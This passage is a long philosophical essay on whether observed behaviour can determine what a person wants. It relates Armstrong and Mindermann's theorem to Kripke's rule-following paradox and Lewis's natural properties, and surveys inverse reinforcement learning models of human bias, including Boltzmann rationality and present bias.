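The comparison with physics also has limits. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that nobody needs to divide a policy into a planner and a reward function to predict behaviour, or to divide history into laws and initial conditions to predict events. The division matters for counterfactual questions, such as whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the only law is "E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so events would have gone on exactly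 as they did. Shah accepted that simplicity alone might well fail to find laws that answer such questions correctly. If it succeeded, he thought, that would be because the world runs on a simple rule that stays the same whatever the starting conditions. But he would be astonished if human behaviour were driven by a reward function in people's heads that they were trying to maximise.

Another difference came up in the same discussion. The laws of physics apply at every moment, so the history of the world contains a vast number of examples of what they do to different states, and a proposed law has to fit all of them. A person's complete behaviour contains only one example of what their planner does to a reward function, so a proposed planner has to give the right result only once.

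### Where to divide the program

Kokotajlo's objection to the conjecture succeeds, since none of the three arguments compares the sensible pair with the shortest program for the policy. But even if that program did contain the sensible pair, an observer might not recognise it. The shopkeeper's sums are simple enough to show why. A short program produces all his answers:

*Take each column, add the digits and keep the last digit of the result.*

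If he means no-carry addition, the whole program describes the function he means, and his performance profile changes nothing. If he means addition, the word "add" describes the function he means, and the rest of the program is his performance profile. The two readings use the same program but divide it in different places. Finding the shortest program doesn't show where to divide it, and the two readings may not differ in length. Kokotajlo expected a similar difficulty with people. He thought a better theory of the mind would probably have many components, and that there would be philosophical debates about which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

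The sign flip is an even harder case. Kokotajlo argued that if simplicity couldn't exclude it, simplicity would be useless everywhere, because we can add two changes that cancel out to any theory. A search that starts with the shortest programs would find the original theory before the altered one. This is a good reply when the altered theory is the original plus some extra code, but a flipped pair may not need any. In the working-day example, suppose working is worth 1 and resting is worth −1, and the person picks the higher number in the morning and always rests in the evening. In the flipped account, working is worth −1 and resting is worth 1, and the person picks the lower number in the morning. Both descriptions have the same length. The ordinary account would be shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list but not the smallest, but only because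 of the choice of language.

Physicists could also flip a sign, calling electrons positive and protons negative, without changing any prediction, and they would regard the change as notational. An engineer might likewise call −R a cost and say that the person minimises it, but a helper has to know whether to raise or lower the number. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would settle this. The assumption adds very little information, but the observer has to supply it.

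Simplicity seems to guide some everyday judgements about motives. In an example of Kokotajlo's, someone says they care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. They might really care, with a separate excuse for each of these, or they might just want others to think they do. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would find it more convincing. But how simple each explanation looks depends on what we already believe about people. If we knew that most people who care about the poor are forgetful, short of money and badly informed about charities, we could cover all the excuses by saying that this person is typical.

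### Kripke's reasons for rejecting simplicity

The choice of language is also a problem for the answer to Kripke's sceptic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain time and blue afterwards. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green", but Goodman argued that this depends on which words a language treats as basic. Kowalenko shows that the argument applies equally to "quus". A language could have one basic sign for quaddition and another for a partner function, which gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. Its speakers would have to define addition in two parts, as quaddition when both numbers are below 57 and the partner function otherwise, so addition would look more complicated to them than quaddition.

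Kripke's own, more basic objection is that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses only when a fact makes one of them true. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a lecture handout on Kripke's book, explains this with his example of electrons. People can't observe electrons directly, so they accept that electrons exist because this is a simple explanation of what they do observe. A being who could see electrons wouldn't need to rely on simplicity. The sceptic claims that even a being who knew every fact about the speaker would find none that made it true that the speaker meant plus and not quus. If so, there is no fact about what the speaker meant for simplicity to help people find.

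Someone could reply, as instrumentalists do about scientific theories, that simplicity makes a theory useful whether or not the theory is true. An instrumentalist about meaning could say that "the speaker means addition" is the most useful summary of the speaker's behaviour, without claiming anything more. According to the handout, this position is close to the sceptic's own, since it gives up the claim that there is a fact about what the speaker means.

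According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke and Wright also object that speakers don't infer what they mean from the simplest explanation of their past answers. If they did, it would be hard to see why their statements about their own meaning should carry any special authority.

The objection about self-knowledge doesn't affect Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who has to infer what the person wants. The electron example matters more. If there is a fact about what the woman with the watch wants, and her behaviour doesn't settle it, simplicity might be evidence about it, as it is for electrons. If there is no such fact, the simplest compatible pair is only the shortest way to describe her behaviour.

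### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives simplicity a different role. He thinks some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, whereas grue things may have little in common. The most natural properties include having a certain electric charge and being a sphere. The more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what a word refers to.

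On this view, what a speaker means depends partly on what they do and partly on the thing meant. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemistry of matter change abruptly at Bruce's boundary but not at the chunk's, so Bruce is a much better candidate for what the name "Bruce" refers to. People can still refer to unnatural things, such as grue. But if two interpretations fit a speaker equally well in other respects, the one that assigns more natural meanings is correct.

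Lewis applied this idea to Kripke's example. He accepted the naive answer to the sceptic, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get bigger. Defending this answer requires a theory on which all cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Neither adding nor quadding is perfectly natural, but quadding, he wrote, is "worse by a disjunction", and is therefore a less eligible thing for the speaker to intend.

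This proposal avoids Kripke's objection about the higher being. For Lewis, naturalness is part of what makes it true that the speaker meant addition, rather than evidence for a separate fact about what the speaker meant. A being who knew how the speaker used "+" and which functions were natural would therefore know what "+" meant.

Lewis also answers the problem about languages. He needed a standard of simplicity for his account of scientific laws, and proposed comparing theories only when their basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's restriction to reasonable languages, this limits which languages can be used to measure simplicity, but it also gives a reason for preferring some vocabularies to others. Lewis admitted that it was still hard to say what simplicity is, but thought the problem would be insoluble if all vocabularies were equally good.

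The result of no-carry addition depends on how people write numbers. In base ten, 19 and 19 give 28. In base eight, people write 19 as 23, and adding 23 and 23 requires no carrying, so the result is 46, which is 38 in base ten. The result of ordinary addition doesn't depend on notation, so addition has a good claim to be more natural. Lewis could therefore say that the shopkeeper means addition, although no-carry addition fits his answers better. But then the second shopkeeper, who counts 38 eggs and sees nothing wrong with his answer of 28, might mean addition too. To treat the two men differently, Lewis has to balance naturalness against how well a meaning fits the rest of what someone says and does. He accepts this, but that doesn't settle how much each should count.

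### Objections to naturalness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to the appeal to naturalness. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in scientific laws. No-carry addition suggests that some functions are less arbitrary than others, but not that they are less arbitrary in the sense that matters to physics. Others argue that even if naturalness selects the right function, it can't explain why the speaker ought to answer 125. The objection about self-knowledge also applies, because people don't work out what they mean from facts about naturalness. And if the structure of the world does so much to settle what people mean, speakers may seem to contribute too little.

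Naturalness is also hard to measure. One of Lewis's suggestions was to use the length of a term's shortest definition in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. According to *Martians and the Gruesome*, a blog post about Goodman's problem, this would exclude most explanations outside physics. "Weekday" would have a hopelessly long definition, yet it is hard to explain traffic without distinguishing weekdays from weekends. Economists likewise talk about seasonally adjusted falls in sales, although some philosophers regard a definition that refers to calendar dates as a sign of a grue-like term.

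Naturalness does little to rule out the sign flip. If a reward function is natural, its negative seems just as natural, as with positive and negative charge. Lewis recognised that perverse interpretations of a person could be coherent because one error makes up for another, as in the sign flip. But he also held that if someone's beliefs and desires make raising a hand a good way to get what they want, those beliefs and desires should typically cause an intention to raise it. This principle counts against the sign flip, because someone who always did the opposite of what would satisfy their desires would violate it. However, the principle is an assumption about planners, not about which properties are natural.

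### Ranking reward functions

An observer could adapt Lewis's idea by ranking reward functions by how natural they are and treating the more natural ones as more likely. Nobody could learn this ranking from the policy, so it would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

A defender of Lewis could reply that naturalness is objective, and that scientists discover which properties are natural for reasons that have nothing to do with human wants. Even if that is true, the observer must also assume that people tend to want natural things. Physics doesn't support this assumption, and many ordinary wants count against it. Many people want Saturdays off, for example, but a Saturday off is very hard to define in terms of particles and fields. By that standard, a desire to be surrounded by as much mass as possible would be far more natural. Ranking properties by naturalness also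 wouldn't help with the woman who takes her pills early, because a six-hour interval is no more natural than a five-hour one.

The observer could instead rank reward functions by how common they are among human beings, so that wanting Saturdays off would rank well above wanting to be near large masses. This ranking would be much more useful, and it would be an empirical claim about human psychology, not a judgement about what people ought to want. But to find out what people commonly want, the observer would have to interpret their behaviour, which requires already assuming something about their mistakes.

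## Whether there is a further fact that behaviour leaves out

A policy leaves out how a person makes decisions, so two people with the same policy could make theirs in different ways. Facts about how each person decides might then show what that person wants, even though their behaviour doesn't. To use such facts, an observer would have to look inside a person's mind or brain and recognise a goal there.

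### Alice's poker hand

*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes Armstrong's example, a hand of poker that Xavier O'Rourke devised. Everyone has folded except Alice and Bob. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He has raised the bet and is playing with great confidence. Alice has no money left to raise, so she must either fold or call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards.

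She may think Bob almost certainly lacks the winning pair because it is so rare, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he has it. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose to Bob because she would like to take him home and thinks a win would put him in a good mood. If she calls, she could want the money and expect to win, or want Bob to win and expect to lose.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong grants that Alice's other behaviour, such as how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she tells her closest friends, would normally reveal what she wants. But this is because people already make many assumptions about one another. The theorem also allows for an Alice who wants Bob but acts, in every situation, exactly as someone who wanted money would.

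*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* looks inside her head by supposing that she runs a short program:

P_win = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

If P_win > 0.55, call; otherwise, fold.

Here h₁ estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards she can see, treating Bob's cards as random, and h₂ estimates it from Bob's behaviour. The number a sets the weight of each estimate. In this hand h₁ is high, because four tens nearly always win, and h₂ is low, because Bob looks confident. Replacing > with < makes Alice call when she expects to lose.

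| Program | Estimated chance of winning | Action | What Alice seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| >, a = 1 | High | Call | Money |
| >, a = 0 | Low | Fold | Money |
| <, a = 1 | High | Fold | Bob |
| <, a = 0 | Low | Call | Bob |

Alice might call Bob's bet in poker because she trusts her cards and wants money, or because she judges by Bob's manner and wants to lose. These two versions of Alice run different programs, so an observer who could read the code would seem able to tell which one she was.

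But this depends on what the variables mean. There is little doubt about h₁, which rises with the strength of Alice's hand. We can tell from the code only that h₂ falls when Bob looks confident. (The post describes it as rising at one point, but then the program would not give these results.) Suppose Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer who looks confident when his cards are bad. A low h₂ could then represent a low chance that Bob will win. On that reading, the same code, with < and a = 0, calls because Alice expects to win, and she wants money after all.

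### What the variables mean

Armstrong thinks a richer program would leave fewer readings open. Suppose h₂ learns from experience, so that whenever Bob turns out to have had a strong hand, it gives a lower number the next time he behaves the same way. It would then be hard to deny that h₂ estimates Alice's chance of winning.

Learning can go wrong too. Armstrong shows this with Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a word on the table and a teammate guesses the word. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin". Alice's program picks the word closest to the clue on its map of Bob's mental associations, and chooses "New York", a coastal city. After each round it adjusts the map in the wrong direction. Alice might be trying to win with a terrible map of Bob's associations, or trying to lose with a map of what Bob doesn't mean.

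Armstrong suggests that we could decide between these by looking at the rest of Alice's program. If the map is part of a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, then it is a bad map of his associations and she is trying to win. Jackman similarly treated mistakes as dispositions that conflict with much else about the speaker. In both cases, someone still has to decide how much the surrounding connections count.

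In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong explains that looking inside an algorithm avoids the theorem because algorithms with the same policy can differ internally. He proposes looking for moments when a person imagines a situation and labels some outcome as better or worse. He says that treating these labels as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. A critic replied that an observer would also need assumptions to find the labels. For example, someone who imagines a friend's reaction has a model in their head of the friend's likes and dislikes, which are not their own.

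A human brain is much harder to read than Alice's program. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let a machine identify the rest. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for this to work, because the brain uses the same machinery for different purposes. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust.

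A commenter asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a further rule for deriving the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Armstrong answered that several sets of labels can fit the same algorithm. An observer could label channels that merely pass information along as "beliefs" and "preferences", and count everything else, including the parts we would ordinarily call beliefs and preferences, as machinery for selecting actions. This labelling is the indifferent pair applied to the brain's internal parts. To exclude it, the observer has to assume something about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs.

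### A chess program in reverse

The sign flip is even harder to detect by looking inside the agent. Veedrac, a commenter on Armstrong's work, imagined a chess computer that searches for the move with the highest score, where winning scores highest. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score and makes the program search for the lowest, it plays the same moves. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, this changes (p, R) to (−p, −R).

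Now suppose the reversed program runs on a computer where the bit that normally marks a number as negative marks it as positive. The physical process is then the same as when the original program runs on an ordinary computer, with exactly the same wires active, even though the original plays to win and the reversed program plays to lose and always fails. Veedrac concluded that the difference between the programs lies in how we describe the machine.

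Veedrac objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown only that two descriptions of a person are about equally simple. The same might not be true of two physical people, one who competently pursues good things and one who pursues bad things but does the opposite of what would achieve them. Veedrac compared this to a map of mountains. Going downhill on the map is no simpler than going uphill on a copy with all the heights reversed. On real mountains, though, a thing that moves downhill can be much simpler than one that works out the reversed heights and climbs those. Likewise, misery might be bad in itself, and people might avoid it for that reason. A creature that sought misery and always missed it would then be different from them, and perhaps more complicated.

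Armstrong replied that observers infer what is bad from what people avoid, so people might be avoiding misery by accident while trying to avoid its opposite. This is a good reply if behaviour is the only evidence, but Veedrac was appealing to how misery feels. If it feels bad whatever anyone does about it, the feeling is a fact about the person that a policy leaves out. That fact could settle the sign in cases of severe suffering, but it would settle much less elsewhere, since people willingly accept some pain, and the woman with the watch probably has no feeling that distinguishes a six-hour schedule from a five-hour one. Veedrac also admitted that it remained a mystery why evolution matched bad feelings with avoidance.

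### Kripke on machines

Kripke argued that a machine's physical workings do not determine which function it computes. He sketched the argument in a long footnote to his book and developed it, this time as his own view, in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs it from a transcript. Kripke directed the argument against functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. Functionalists think the same mental process can occur in different materials, just as a mechanical adding machine can carry a 1 by turning a gear and an electronic one can do it by sending a pulse.

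Kripke asks what makes a physical process count as multiplication. No machine with a fixed amount of memory can multiply every pair of numbers, so that ability can't be the answer. An abstract program with unlimited memory could do it, but every physical machine that runs the program will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down. The machine's actual outputs therefore also fit what Burgess calls "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero for the rest.

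A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not specify what that is. This is a problem for the functionalist answer that the machine multiplies because it would give the product if it never malfunctioned. An engineer can say only that the machine is malfunctioning *as a multiplier* or *as a nultiplier*. For example, a till that gives 28 for 19 + 19 is faulty as an adding machine but works correctly as a machine for no-carry addition, and its circuits are the same under both descriptions.

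We rarely notice this with real tills, because their designers intended them to add. Kripke asks about a machine that just fell from the sky. Burgess thinks brains are in the same position, unless a god designed them and has told us what they are for. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts that pump blood, but in Burgess's view it doesn't give hearts a purpose. Philosophers who base normal conditions on evolution would disagree.

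*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual definition of computation, applied to physical machines, survives Kripke's criticisms and need not be circular. If Kripke is right, though, an observer who knew everything about the shopkeeper's brain would know every step by which he reaches 28, but still couldn't tell whether leaving out the carry was a fault. The observer would need some further fact, or a decision about what to count as a fault.

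### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong concludes that saying someone has certain preferences means taking a stance towards them, an interpretation adopted for some purpose, rather than stating a fact about the world. People take similar stances towards one another because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy, and this agreement makes preferences seem like part of the world. The same machinery once led people to explain thunder by Thor's anger, an idea that is simple for humans but far more complicated than electromagnetism for anything without human emotions. In Armstrong's view, a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and conclude, without being mistaken, that they were fully rational.

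This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that behaviour doesn't settle what people prefer. It is also hard to reconcile with Armstrong's own treatment of Alice. If a rich enough program leaves only a few sensible readings of its variables, an interpreter who ignored the program's structure would be making a mistake.

Armstrong suggested that human values don't exist in the world to be learned, but that people's models of each other's values do. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* replied that those models can be wrong. If I think you value one thing, but would decide after long reflection that you value another, a machine that copies my present model will get your values wrong. Armstrong asked what could make the second answer your actual values. The commenter could offer only a rough definition, in terms of what an interpreter would conclude with enough time and information.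 This definition relies on normal conditions for the interpreter instead of the person interpreted.

The critic also pointed out that people's methods of interpreting one another are as hard to identify as their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but he didn't think either task was impossible.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke's response to the sceptic, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, also relies on agreement between people. He calls it a sceptical solution because it keeps the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a speaker makes it true that they mean addition. It explains why people may still say that a speaker means addition.

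According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a community may say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases. His wrong answers must not often be bizarre, as 5 would be for 68 + 57, and should look like mistakes in following the usual procedure. Such judgments help people decide whom to deal with. For example, a customer who wants five apples has good reason to care whether the grocer counts the way everyone else does.

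The first shopkeeper would pass this test, because he agrees with his neighbours on simple sums and his mistakes come from leaving out one familiar step. The solution also avoids Boghossian's objection that a whole community can mistake a cow for a horse, because it uses agreement to determine when people may say that someone means horse, without making whatever the community agrees on correct.

The main objection is that the solution relies on the kind of fact it is meant to do without. On one version of the solution, all statements about what people mean are false but useful, so long as people follow a norm about when to make them. But if there are no facts about following rules, nobody follows that norm. On another version, these statements aren't meant to state facts, much as "Let's write a fugue!" expresses a plan. But even that sentence has conditions of correct use, since Glenn should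 be planning to write a fugue if he says it. A sceptic could propose instead that he should be planning to write a fugue before a certain date and a novel after it. Rejecting this proposal seems to require a fact about what Glenn's words mean.

George Wilson interprets Kripke's Wittgenstein as rejecting only one picture of facts about meaning, in which speakers first single out a property and then attach a word to it. Wilson proposes instead that what people mean gets settled over time. Critics object that this makes meaning too subjective, or that the sceptic can raise the same challenge again.

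Armstrong's view is less open to the charge that it undermines itself, because it denies only facts about preferences. He can still treat it as a fact that people have certain models of one another. But a model of someone's preferences has content too, and the sceptic's argument applies to anything with content. Armstrong would therefore have to explain why the argument rules out facts about preferences but not facts about people's models of them.

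### Facts that do not reduce to others

A realist can reply that there is a fact about what the woman with the watch wants, whether or not anyone can derive it from other facts. Non-reductionists add that nobody can explain this fact in terms of her behaviour, her dispositions or any other facts that don't already involve meaning or wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats non-reductionism and dispositionalism as the two leading attempts to answer the sceptic directly, by identifying a fact that makes it true that a speaker means addition. Boghossian's criticisms of dispositionalism led him to a non-reductionist view.

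Non-reductionism can account for error. If the shopkeeper is in the state of meaning addition, 28 is the wrong answer, however often he gives it. Kripke thought this view might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because it leaves the state mysterious. Its defenders can answer that some things can't be explained in other terms, and that people know what it is to mean or want something.

On this view, the theorem concerns only what an observer can know. The woman's goal is real, but an observer has only indirect evidence for it, as with the electron in Kripke's example. Non-reductionism provides no way to weigh that evidence, so it would not by itself help a machine choose between six hours and five.

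### The trilemma about interpretation

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes and wants. To work it out from the physical truths about her, their ideal interpreter must rule out every incorrect interpretation without any prior knowledge of what she thinks or means.

Decision theory seemed to make this possible. According to its representation theorems, if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, we can calculate from them how likely the person thinks various things are and how much they want them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem is inadequate for the interpreter's purposes in at least one of three ways.

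Jeffrey's theory places fairly weak conditions on Karla's preferences, but it allows several incompatible accounts of her beliefs. This also affects what her words mean. Davidson's interpreter finds out which sentences Karla holds true, then chooses the translation that makes as many of them true as possible. Suppose her choices fit a probability of 0.6 for one sentence and 0.4 for another, and fit the reverse equally well. If she holds true whatever she considers more likely than not, the interpreter can't tell which of the two sentences she accepts, and may end up with two different translations. Lewis's natural properties don't help, since neither set of probabilities is more natural than the other.

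Savage's theory gives a single answer, but they argue that no actual person meets its conditions. Interpretationists, who think that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable in this way, would have to say that anyone who doesn't meet those conditions has no beliefs or desires.

Other theorems rely on information that the interpreter can't get. James Joyce adds to Jeffrey's theory a ranking of how confident Karla is in different claims. This ranking would settle the matter, but it is part of what the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. The interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but no such offer would reveal which conditional she would rather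 have true.

They don't claim that a better theory is impossible, but they doubt that anyone will find one. It would need conditions weak enough for ordinary people to meet but strong enough to leave only one interpretation. The trilemma also arises even if Karla always chooses rationally. If she had biases, an interpreter would have to work those out too.

### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the trilemma does not apply to Lewis's view, because Lewis never held that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. Lewis was a functionalist who thought that everyday psychology implicitly defines beliefs and desires by their typical causes and effects, and that they are whatever inner states play those roles.

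A state counts as a particular desire because of the role it typically plays in people, even if it plays a different role in one individual. Lewis's example, Karl, might want fame although nothing in his behaviour suggests it, because he is in a state that amounts to wanting fame in most people. Likewise, the woman with the fast watch might be in a state that leads people with accurate watches to take a pill every six hours. She would then want one every six hours, even though her behaviour fits wanting one every five hours just as well.

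Elliott answers each part of the trilemma. To avoid underdetermination, Lewis looks beyond choices to how a person would behave after receiving different evidence. Someone who fears clowns is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes, even if they never meet a clown. Lewis also limits what people can intelligibly want, which rules out a basic desire for a saucer of mud.

The theorems can fail to apply to a person, because they impose strong conditions to prove that there is only one interpretation, and a person can have beliefs and desires without meeting those conditions. Everyday psychology expects people to be only roughly rational.

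Inaccessibility is a problem only if the interpreter has to know some mental facts before working out the others. On Lewis's theory, an interpreter solves for experiences, beliefs, desires and options all at once. This helps rule out interpreting someone as an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that they can only do what they actually do. An option-fatalist never chooses badly, so this interpretation fits any behaviour, as the greedy pair does. Elliott would reject the interpretation because nobody with reasonable starting beliefs and a normal life's evidence would come to believe this.

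Not all of this helps against Armstrong and Mindermann. Their observer already knows how the person would respond to any evidence, since that is part of the policy. Lewis adds the typical role of inner states and the limits on what people can intelligibly believe and want. For Lewis, desires by definition typically lead people towards what they desire, which rules out the sign flip. A machine that started without everyday psychology would still need someone to supply this definition, so in practice the definition would serve as a normative assumption.

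Lewis only sketched these principles, and he expected them to leave some unusual cases indeterminate. He preferred to interpret a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as a unit. Two people hardly ever share an entire system, so what is typical has to depend partly on possible people who are similar to actual ones. Interpreting whole systems makes the theory harder to apply, but it also means that Lewis doesn't need the brain to divide neatly into separate beliefs and desires.

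His use of "typically" offers some defence against Kripke's argument about machines, because how a state usually works in a population is a fact that doesn't depend on what anything is supposed to do. But some errors are typical too. Seeing an arbitrary number changes what many people will pay for chocolate, and Armstrong has argued that this bias is formally very close to a taste. Counting the people it affects would not show whether the bias is part of wanting chocolate or interferes with that desire.

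## Models of human bias as assumptions about normal conditions

Researchers who build programs to infer what people want have to decide whether a bias is part of a desire or interferes with it. They do this by choosing a planner, or a small range of planners, which Skalse calls a behavioural model.

The choice of planner determines when a person's behaviour shows what they want. Given a planner p and a reward function R, the person acts well wherever p(R) picks an action that is best under R, and makes a mistake everywhere else. The situations where they act well play the same role as normal conditions in a theory of meaning.

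### The locked dessert

Every morning, a person locks a dessert in a cupboard. Every evening, someone else in the house takes it out and serves it, and the person eats it. By eating it, the person loses a later health benefit.

One explanation, Reading A, is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is available now. Suppose the dessert is worth 10 to the person and the health benefit 15, but they count anything delayed at half its value. In the morning both are in the future, so they compare 5 with 7.5 and lock the dessert away. In the evening the dessert is on the table, so they compare 10 with 7.5 and eat it.

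On Reading B, the person misjudges how much they will enjoy things. The dessert is worth 16 and the health benefit 15, but in the morning the person expects the dessert to be worth only 10. They compare 10 with 15 and lock the dessert away. In the evening they know how good it is, compare 16 with 15 and eat it.

| | Morning: dessert against health | Evening: dessert against health | Really prefers | Mistake |
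|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 5 against 7.5 | 10 against 7.5 | Health | Eating the dessert |
| Reading B | 10 against 15 | 16 against 15 | Dessert | Locking it away |

Both readings fit the same behaviour, but a helper who accepted Reading A would keep the cupboard shut, while one who accepted Reading B would remove the lock.

An observer could try to separate the readings by offering the person a spoonful in the morning. On Reading B, the taste should correct the forecast, so the person should leave the cupboard unlocked. On Reading A, they should lock it as usual, because the rest of the dessert is still hours away. But if they leave it unlocked, a defender of Reading A can reply that the taste was itself a temptation. If they lock it, a defender of Reading B can reply that one spoonful wasn't enough to correct the forecast. By Theorem 1, some such reply is always available, and neither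 of these is far-fetched.

Reading A treats the morning as normal, and Reading B treats the evening as normal. Boghossian required a theorist to describe normal conditions in a way that excluded every mistake without mentioning meanings or beliefs. Engineers don't have to meet all of this demand, because they are trying to find out what someone wants, not to explain what wanting is, so they may mention temptation, for instance. But anyone who calls the evening a temptation has already assumed that the person would be better off, by their own standards, without the dessert.

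### Rational and noisily rational people

If researchers assume perfect rationality, they treat all conditions as normal and no action as an error. A program that assumed this about the person with the dessert would need a reward function that favoured both locking the dessert away and eating it, perhaps because the person enjoys the ritual. The reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does, would also fit the behaviour.

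Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues still rely on this assumption in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where they try to learn how much weight an agent gives to each of several values. They fix the list of values beforehand, represent the agent's overall reward as a weighted sum of them, and assume that the observed agent acts optimally. They test the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network based on Shanghai's. If a driver took a slow road out of habit, the method would have to attribute the choice to some weighting of the listed values.

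Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action and then act as well as possible:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

The discount rate γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. If β is 0, they act at random, and as β grows they come closer to perfect rationality.

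Suppose that health is worth 15, the dessert 10, and β is 0.2. The formula then gives the person a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent, of eating the dessert on a given evening. The probability of eating it ten evenings in a row is only about two in a million, so a program given that record would look for a different reward function. If it treated each morning and each evening as a choice between dessert and health, its data would contain ten choices of each. The best fit would be that the two are worth the same and the person chooses at random. But the person's behaviour is completely regular, and both Reading A and Reading B imply a definite preference.

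Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which people this model suits. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find a reward function with the same best policies as the person's true one if the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best actions more often than any others. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula. A program that assumes perfect rationality has no such guarantee for people who depart from it in any way.

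In effect, noisy rationality treats as normal whatever a person does most often in a given situation. It therefore rules out regular mistakes, as does Warren's appeal to stable dispositions.

Researchers can correct for this by varying β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a program learns a reward function from their choices. Earlier methods assigned a β to each annotator or each kind of situation. The paper's method adjusts β for individual responses, because lowering it for a whole situation would also discard the judgements of people who had avoided the bias.

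Assigning a low β to a judgement treats it as made under abnormal conditions, so someone has to decide which judgements get a low β. A program that set β to 0 for the evenings would use only the morning judgements and infer that the person preferred health, whereas setting β to 0 for the mornings would lead it to infer that they preferred dessert.

### Named biases

Other methods build a specific bias into the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) lists methods that model people as short-sighted, averse to risk or wrong about how the world works. Researchers often model a form of present bias. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but on day 30 some of them take the $100 instead of waiting another day.

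A model of this bias also has to specify whether people anticipate it. Naive planners assume they will want the same thing later, while sophisticated ones expect to change their minds and plan around it. On Reading A, the person with the dessert is sophisticated, since a naive planner would see no need for a lock. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, a sophisticated agent takes a longer and more dangerous route to a large reward to avoid passing a small one. An observer who didn't consider temptation might think the agent liked danger.

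If the model includes the right bias, a person's mistakes can even reveal their preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes an agent near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

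Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. A program that modeled only present bias might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

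### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner instead of having researchers specify it. They accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and looked for the weakest additional assumptions that would make this possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This assumption isn't enough on its own, because someone who consistently tries to minimise −R also satisfies it. So they also assumed either that the researchers know what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

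The demonstrators in their experiment were programs that moved around small random mazes in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or present-biased (naive or sophisticated). Each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network designed to imitate planning served as the planner.

When the researchers assumed known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks until it reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour from those rewards. They then held the network fixed and, in 1,000 other tasks, adjusted the reward function until the network's output matched the demonstrator's behaviour. When they assumed near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the network and the reward functions together to fit the biased behaviour.

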